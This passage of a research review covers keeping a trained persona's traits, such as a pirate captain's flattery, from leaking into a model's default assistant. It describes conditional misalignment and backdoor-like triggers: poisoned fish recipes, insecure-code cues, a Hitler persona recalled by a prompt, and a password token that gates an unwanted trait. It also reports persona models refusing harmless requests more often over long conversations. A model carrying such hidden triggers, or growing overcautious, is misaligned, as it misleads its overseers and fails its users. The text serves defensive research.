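### From distance to leakage

The Assistant Axis shows which roles are far from the assistant, but Lu and colleagues trained no models, so they couldn't measure leakage. The best available evidence linking distance to leakage comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that greater distance before training correlated with narrower learning, but they tested no role prompts in dialect.

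Other internal measurements can predict the results of training. Before fine-tuning, Grant and colleagues used the training signal to predict that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy but a sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. At the highest strength they tested, the evil vector lowered the sycophancy score from 94 to 59, while the sycophancy vector lowered the evil score only from 92 to 81. These predictions were about protecting against a trait, not about whether it spreads from one persona to another.

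No published experiment appears to have tested whether a role's position on the Assistant Axis predicts its leakage. Researchers could test this by training the same trait into a few dozen roles, each with its own role prompt, and checking the prediction on roles they had not used to develop it. Comparing a pirate prompt in dialect with one in plain English would help isolate the effect of language. If the dialect prompt is further from the assistant and leaks less by the predicted amount, distance would be a good explanation. If it leaks less without being further away, the wording must work in some other way, perhaps as a fixed cue that the model has learned to associate with the trait.

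## Methods for keeping a trained persona separate

A developer who trains a model to adopt a persona such as Captain Blacktooth will probably check whether the default assistant behaves as it did before. This check can miss a trait that appears only when a conversation resembles the training data.

### Traits that the default prompt doesn't reveal

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mix of harmful and ordinary examples. In one design, the training data were recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The researchers then asked eight questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment, each in an ordinary version and in one that mentioned fish or the sea. GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers, all of them to the versions that mentioned fish or the sea.

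Other designs used insecure code as training data. The models looked normal, or nearly so, until the test prompt included a cue from that data, such as a code-like answer format or a mention of teaching.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned, ordinary test | Misaligned, test resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
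| Ordinary chats mixed with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The effect varied a lot. Further training on ordinary chats nearly removed it, and GPT-4o showed almost none of it after training on the teaching requests.

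Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training lowers the loss both by shifting the model's general behaviour and by tying behaviour to features of the context. Ordinary data counteract the general shift but may leave the context-dependent behaviour in place. When a contextual cue for it appears, the misalignment is as broad as usual and not limited to recipes or code.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, each with the same formatting instruction, and 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the model its name in that format, 31% of replies identified it as Hitler. Training with an inoculation prompt that asked for an unexpected character cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. But when the researchers used that prompt again at test time, nearly every reply identified the model as Hitler. Prompts that asked for the opposite, or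 shared a few words with the original prompt, often brought the persona back too. A second inoculation prompt worked better, and only wording very similar to it brought the persona back.

Two changes to the training data reduced misaligned answers in some models. GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers under a prompt that requested them. Under the same prompt, it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training replies, but 11.6% if it had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the writer's reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Self-written replies didn't help Qwen3-32B. All these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning.

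With a pirate persona, the goal is to tie flattery to a context, but the model may learn the wrong one. If the pirate's training conversations are all about ships and the default assistant's are all about tax, the assistant might start flattering anyone who asks about ships. A test with everyday questions would still give a specificity near 1, because few of them would be about ships.

### Stratified inoculation

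Ordinary inoculation puts the same prompt on every training example, so nothing in the data shows where the unwanted trait should stop. *Stratified inoculation*, the method in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, adds that information in three steps:

1. A classifier sorts the training examples. An example counts as safe only if the classifier is highly confident that the unwanted trait is absent.
2. Every other example, including the doubtful ones, gets the inoculation prompt. The safe examples get varied prompts of four kinds: neutral instructions, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite behaviour, and direct instructions not to follow the inoculation prompt.
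3. The developer repeats the safe examples until they fill a chosen share of the training data.

The main experiments used a training set of 5,000 examples. The safe pool held 250 different examples, equal to 5% of that total, but each was repeated about five times, so safe examples filled 1,250 places in the set, or 25%. The other 3,750 examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait.

| Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Model |
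|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself | Sycophancy | Mistral Small 3.2 24B |
| French | Capital letters | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Stating its confidence | Poetic style | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Historical context | Dangerous advice on extreme sports | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Technical terms | Risky financial advice | OLMo 2 32B |

The researchers measured leakage under prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. Some of these prompts resembled the inoculation prompt in structure, keywords or subject, and others negated it. Averaged over the five settings, stratified inoculation reduced leakage to about the level of a model trained only on safe examples. It also preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did.

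The researchers isolated the effect of the prompts by comparing versions with the same examples and no repetition. Giving all the safe examples one neutral prompt substantially restored the wanted trait under ordinary prompts but reduced leakage only modestly. Using all four kinds of prompt kept that benefit and reduced leakage further. On average, leakage fell by a similar amount for kinds of prompt that never appeared with the safe examples, so the model had learned more than which specific kinds of prompt to treat as exceptions.

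Repeating safe examples reduced leakage even when distinct safe examples made up only 1% of the data. Repetition did not reliably strengthen the wanted trait, and using more distinct examples helped more.

One kind of sorting error did much more harm than the other. When examples with the unwanted trait ended up among the safe ones, leakage rose steadily and the trait became more common under neutral prompts. Sending safe examples to the inoculated group did little harm, even though the same error rate misplaced three times as many examples. At an error rate of 10%, 125 misplaced examples with the trait would do more harm than 375 misplaced safe ones.

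The sorting also assumes that the developer knows which trait to look for. The April 2026 experiment on *selective inoculation* looked for unknown traits by comparing the model's internal features on its own replies with those on the training replies. A second model turned the differences into an inoculation prompt. In most cases the prompt suppressed the bad trait in the data, but it had little effect on other bad traits that training produced as side effects.

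An extension of stratified inoculation tests whether a rare word can control when an unwanted trait appears. The bad training examples included the inoculation prompt and the password "dziew". The safe examples had a wrong password or none, and some of them also included the inoculation prompt. After training, the model showed the unwanted trait far more with the correct password than with a wrong one or none. A reserved token with no previous meaning worked about as well.

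The random deployment code in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was just as odd, but it did little to confine the effects of training. That training had no examples with a wrong code, which may explain the difference, although the set-ups differ in other ways. Rare wording may therefore become a good boundary once contrast examples teach the model to use it. Even with such examples, the password without the inoculation prompt partly brought out the trait in some settings.

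### A data mix for Captain Blacktooth

No published study appears to have used stratified inoculation to confine a named persona, so applying it to the captain is an inference. A mix with the same proportions might look like this:

| Examples | Number | Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain | 3,750 | A description of Captain Blacktooth | Dialect, with flattery |
| The default assistant | 500 | No system prompt, the standard one, or varied neutral ones | The original model's own answer, checked for flattery |
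| Other personas | 375 | A rival pirate, a ferry captain, a tax adviser | That character's voice, without flattery |
| Mentions of the captain | 375 | "Do not speak as Captain Blacktooth", or a question about his life | An ordinary answer, without flattery |

The same questions should appear in all four groups, so that a subject such as sailing doesn't become the cue. The rival pirate speaks in dialect without flattering, because if the captain were the only character who spoke in dialect, the model could learn to flatter whenever it writes "arr". The mentions address the failure seen with the quarantine token, where the model responded to related words and often ignored the word "not".

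The sorting results suggest that it matters more to check the 1,250 contrast examples for flattery than to check that every captain's reply contains it, because an assistant that learns to flatter is a bigger problem than a captain who occasionally doesn't. Different contrast examples are also better than repeated ones, if the developer can produce enough of them.

Stratified inoculation may not transfer fully to the captain. Its prompt instructs the model to show the unwanted trait, whereas the captain's description might not mention flattery, so the model would have more to learn from his replies. It is also unclear whether to reword his description, since rewording weakened confinement in several of the earlier inoculation experiments.

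Under the vector model, distinctive language should matter most when contrast examples are missing. Training one captain who speaks in dialect and another who speaks plain English, each with and without the contrast examples, would also test this prediction.

### Separate weights for separate personas

Adapters can separate personas without relying on wording. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) gives each persona its own LoRA parameters and keeps the shared base model frozen. The method can also combine several adapters into one, but then the personas no longer act separately.

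A persona's replies can still influence the main model after the persona's adapter is off, if they remain in the conversation. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) keep a second persona in an adapter that stays off while the main model answers, and they remove the persona's replies from the conversation so that the main model never reads them. A chatbot that alternates between the captain and the assistant would normally keep the captain's flattery in the conversation, where the assistant would read it.

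Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Logic from Persona*, tested a stricter division. They trained adapters for two anime characters, Goku and Makima, and another for giving advice. The advice adapter received only the current request and a few facts about the user, and a character adapter then rewrote the advice in the character's voice. In all 40 comparisons, the advice stayed identical however long and misleading the conversation became. This follows from the design, because the advice adapter never received the rest of the conversation.

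The comparison system handled advice and character in one prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, its score fell from 0.669 to 0.150 as the conversation grew, though much of the drop came from failing to produce the required format. In a preliminary test more relevant to leakage, Nakatsu and Wang used a character's adapter for the advice, and the score was 0.524 instead of 0.583, a difference that could be due to chance. The study covered only two main tasks, with 20 training examples per adapter, and both authors work for the company behind the system.

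*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) gave each user a removable set of personal parameters and measured how much more similar different users' outputs were than the shared model would explain. This contamination score was 0.009 on Phi-3.5-mini and 0.049 on Llama 3.1 8B, which the paper interprets as no leakage between users. These scores don't measure a particular trait, so they can't be converted into the specificity index.

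*SHARP* (2024) found that separate adapters for each role scored lower on role fidelity than a single adapter trained on all the roles, perhaps because a small adapter benefits from the extra data. But according to *Neeko* (2024), a shared adapter that learns characters one after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones. Neeko therefore gives each character its own block of parameters, and a gating network chooses the block based on the prompt.

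With this kind of gate, wording matters again, because a question about pirates could switch on the pirate's block. Distinctive language might make the gate more reliable. An explicit operator setting would avoid the problem.

### Adapters that absorb an unwanted trait

*Inoculation Adapters* uses separate weights during training to keep an unwanted trait out of the final model. The researchers first train an adapter on the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on data with both wanted and unwanted traits. The frozen adapter serves the same purpose as an inoculation prompt. After training, they discard it and keep the second adapter.

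One of the nine set-ups trained a model on French written in a cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an ordinary French word during this training. Inoculation prompting failed here because the original model couldn't write in the cipher when asked.

On average, the basic adapter method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting but kept less of the wanted ones. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In three set-ups, the researchers tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt or resembled it in keywords, structure or subject. Inoculation prompting left many hidden triggers of this kind, but the researchers found none added by the basic adapter method.

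Two variants used trainable gates to control the adapters' strength. Both kept more of the wanted trait, but one showed weak hidden triggers and the other showed several clear ones.

Control adapters had much the same effect as the irrelevant prompts in earlier experiments. A random adapter gave almost no protection, but one trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and unwanted traits. The model may have tied what it learned to that adapter. Conditionalization can therefore happen with weights as well as prompts, though the cue disappears when the developer removes the adapter.

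Keeping the default assistant safe also depends on leaving the base model's weights unchanged. The method in *engineering the generalisation landscape of llms* freezes an adapter that brings out a trait, then trains the base model with the adapter attached. This linked a love of owls to the persona behind emergent misalignment, and that love of owls then appeared after training on several different harmful datasets. If a developer continues to train the base model while the captain's adapter is attached, switching the adapter off no longer restores the original assistant.

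### What to test before release

A useful evaluation would measure flattery before and after training in each of these conditions:

| Condition | Example for the captain | Result if the persona is separate |
|---|---|---|
| The persona | His original description and a new one | Frequent flattery under both |
| The default | No system prompt and several neutral prompts, some unused in training | No increase |
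| Familiar cues | The default prompt with questions about ships, users who write in dialect, or requests not to play him | No increase |
| Similar personas | A rival pirate or a naval officer | No increase |
| Distant personas | A tax adviser or a doctor | No increase |
| Long conversations | Ten turns as the captain, ten as the assistant, and a switch between them | The same result at the start and end |
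| Tool use | Emails and bookings by the captain and by the assistant | Flattery only from the captain |

Personas similar to the trained one need their own test because they may take up its traits too. In *Story Imprinting*, personas set by a system prompt also took up habits from story characters who resembled them. A naval officer persona might therefore learn to flatter even if the default assistant didn't.

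Long conversations can weaken a persona without removing its side effects. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that as conversations went on, models with an assigned persona handled unsafe requests more like models without one. In conversations focused on the persona, they also refused harmless requests more often over time. Ren and colleagues found that a user's stated attitude to risk still affected unrelated choices at the tenth turn in all eight models they tested. The effect faded in only one model, and there it was still nine times the level they treated as negligible.

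The switch back to the assistant persona also matters. Lu and colleagues found that the further a model's first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model answered a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Activation capping could limit this drift, but it would probably also make the captain persona less convincing.

Chat tests alone could also miss leakage during tool use. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which safety training on chats removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

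The evaluation should report each condition separately. If one kind of prompt produces 30% leakage and five others produce none, the average is only 5%. Using each condition's own leakage in the formula gives its specificity, and the lowest value shows where the boundary is weakest.

Detecting rare leaks also requires many samples. If a test finds no flattery in 50 independent replies, the true rate could still be about 6%. At the 0.41% rate that remained after 10,000 ordinary chats, a developer would need about 730 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

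### Whether to give unwanted traits their own persona

Some researchers think a separate persona can usefully hold unwanted traits that training would otherwise put into the default assistant. Developers can't always remove those traits from the data without losing useful examples. If the model learns that only a villain behaves badly, users who never call up the villain should get a better assistant. Dubiński and colleagues partly agree, since the methods they tested often removed misalignment from ordinary conversations and reduced it elsewhere.

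The main worry is that traits the developer wants the assistant to keep may also move to the new persona. If every example of good French comes from the villain, nothing in the training data shows that the assistant should speak French. *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that ordinary inoculation moved wanted traits in this way to some extent. Because strong separation is not always a success, an evaluation should measure the traits the developer wants to keep as well as the ones to confine.

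Contrast examples reduce this problem if they show the assistant using the wanted trait. They are hard to write when the wanted and unwanted traits are closely connected. For example, a developer might want the assistant to have the captain's warmth without his flattery, but judges may disagree about whether a reply is warm or flattering.

Another objection is that the behaviour remains available on request, as the Hitler persona did. The exact prompt used in stratified inoculation also still triggers the behaviour. Adding some safe replies under that prompt makes the trigger less reliable without increasing leakage elsewhere. An operator can also block a password, provided it is the only effective trigger.

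A harmless persona, such as a pirate, is trained to be available on request. For harmful behaviour, discarding an inoculation adapter seems safer than training a villain persona that appears only when prompted, because it removes the weights that carried most of the behaviour. The evidence for this is still limited. *Inoculation Adapters* reports that an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful behaviour found no significant increase over the original model, but the search held only 20 conversations with each model.
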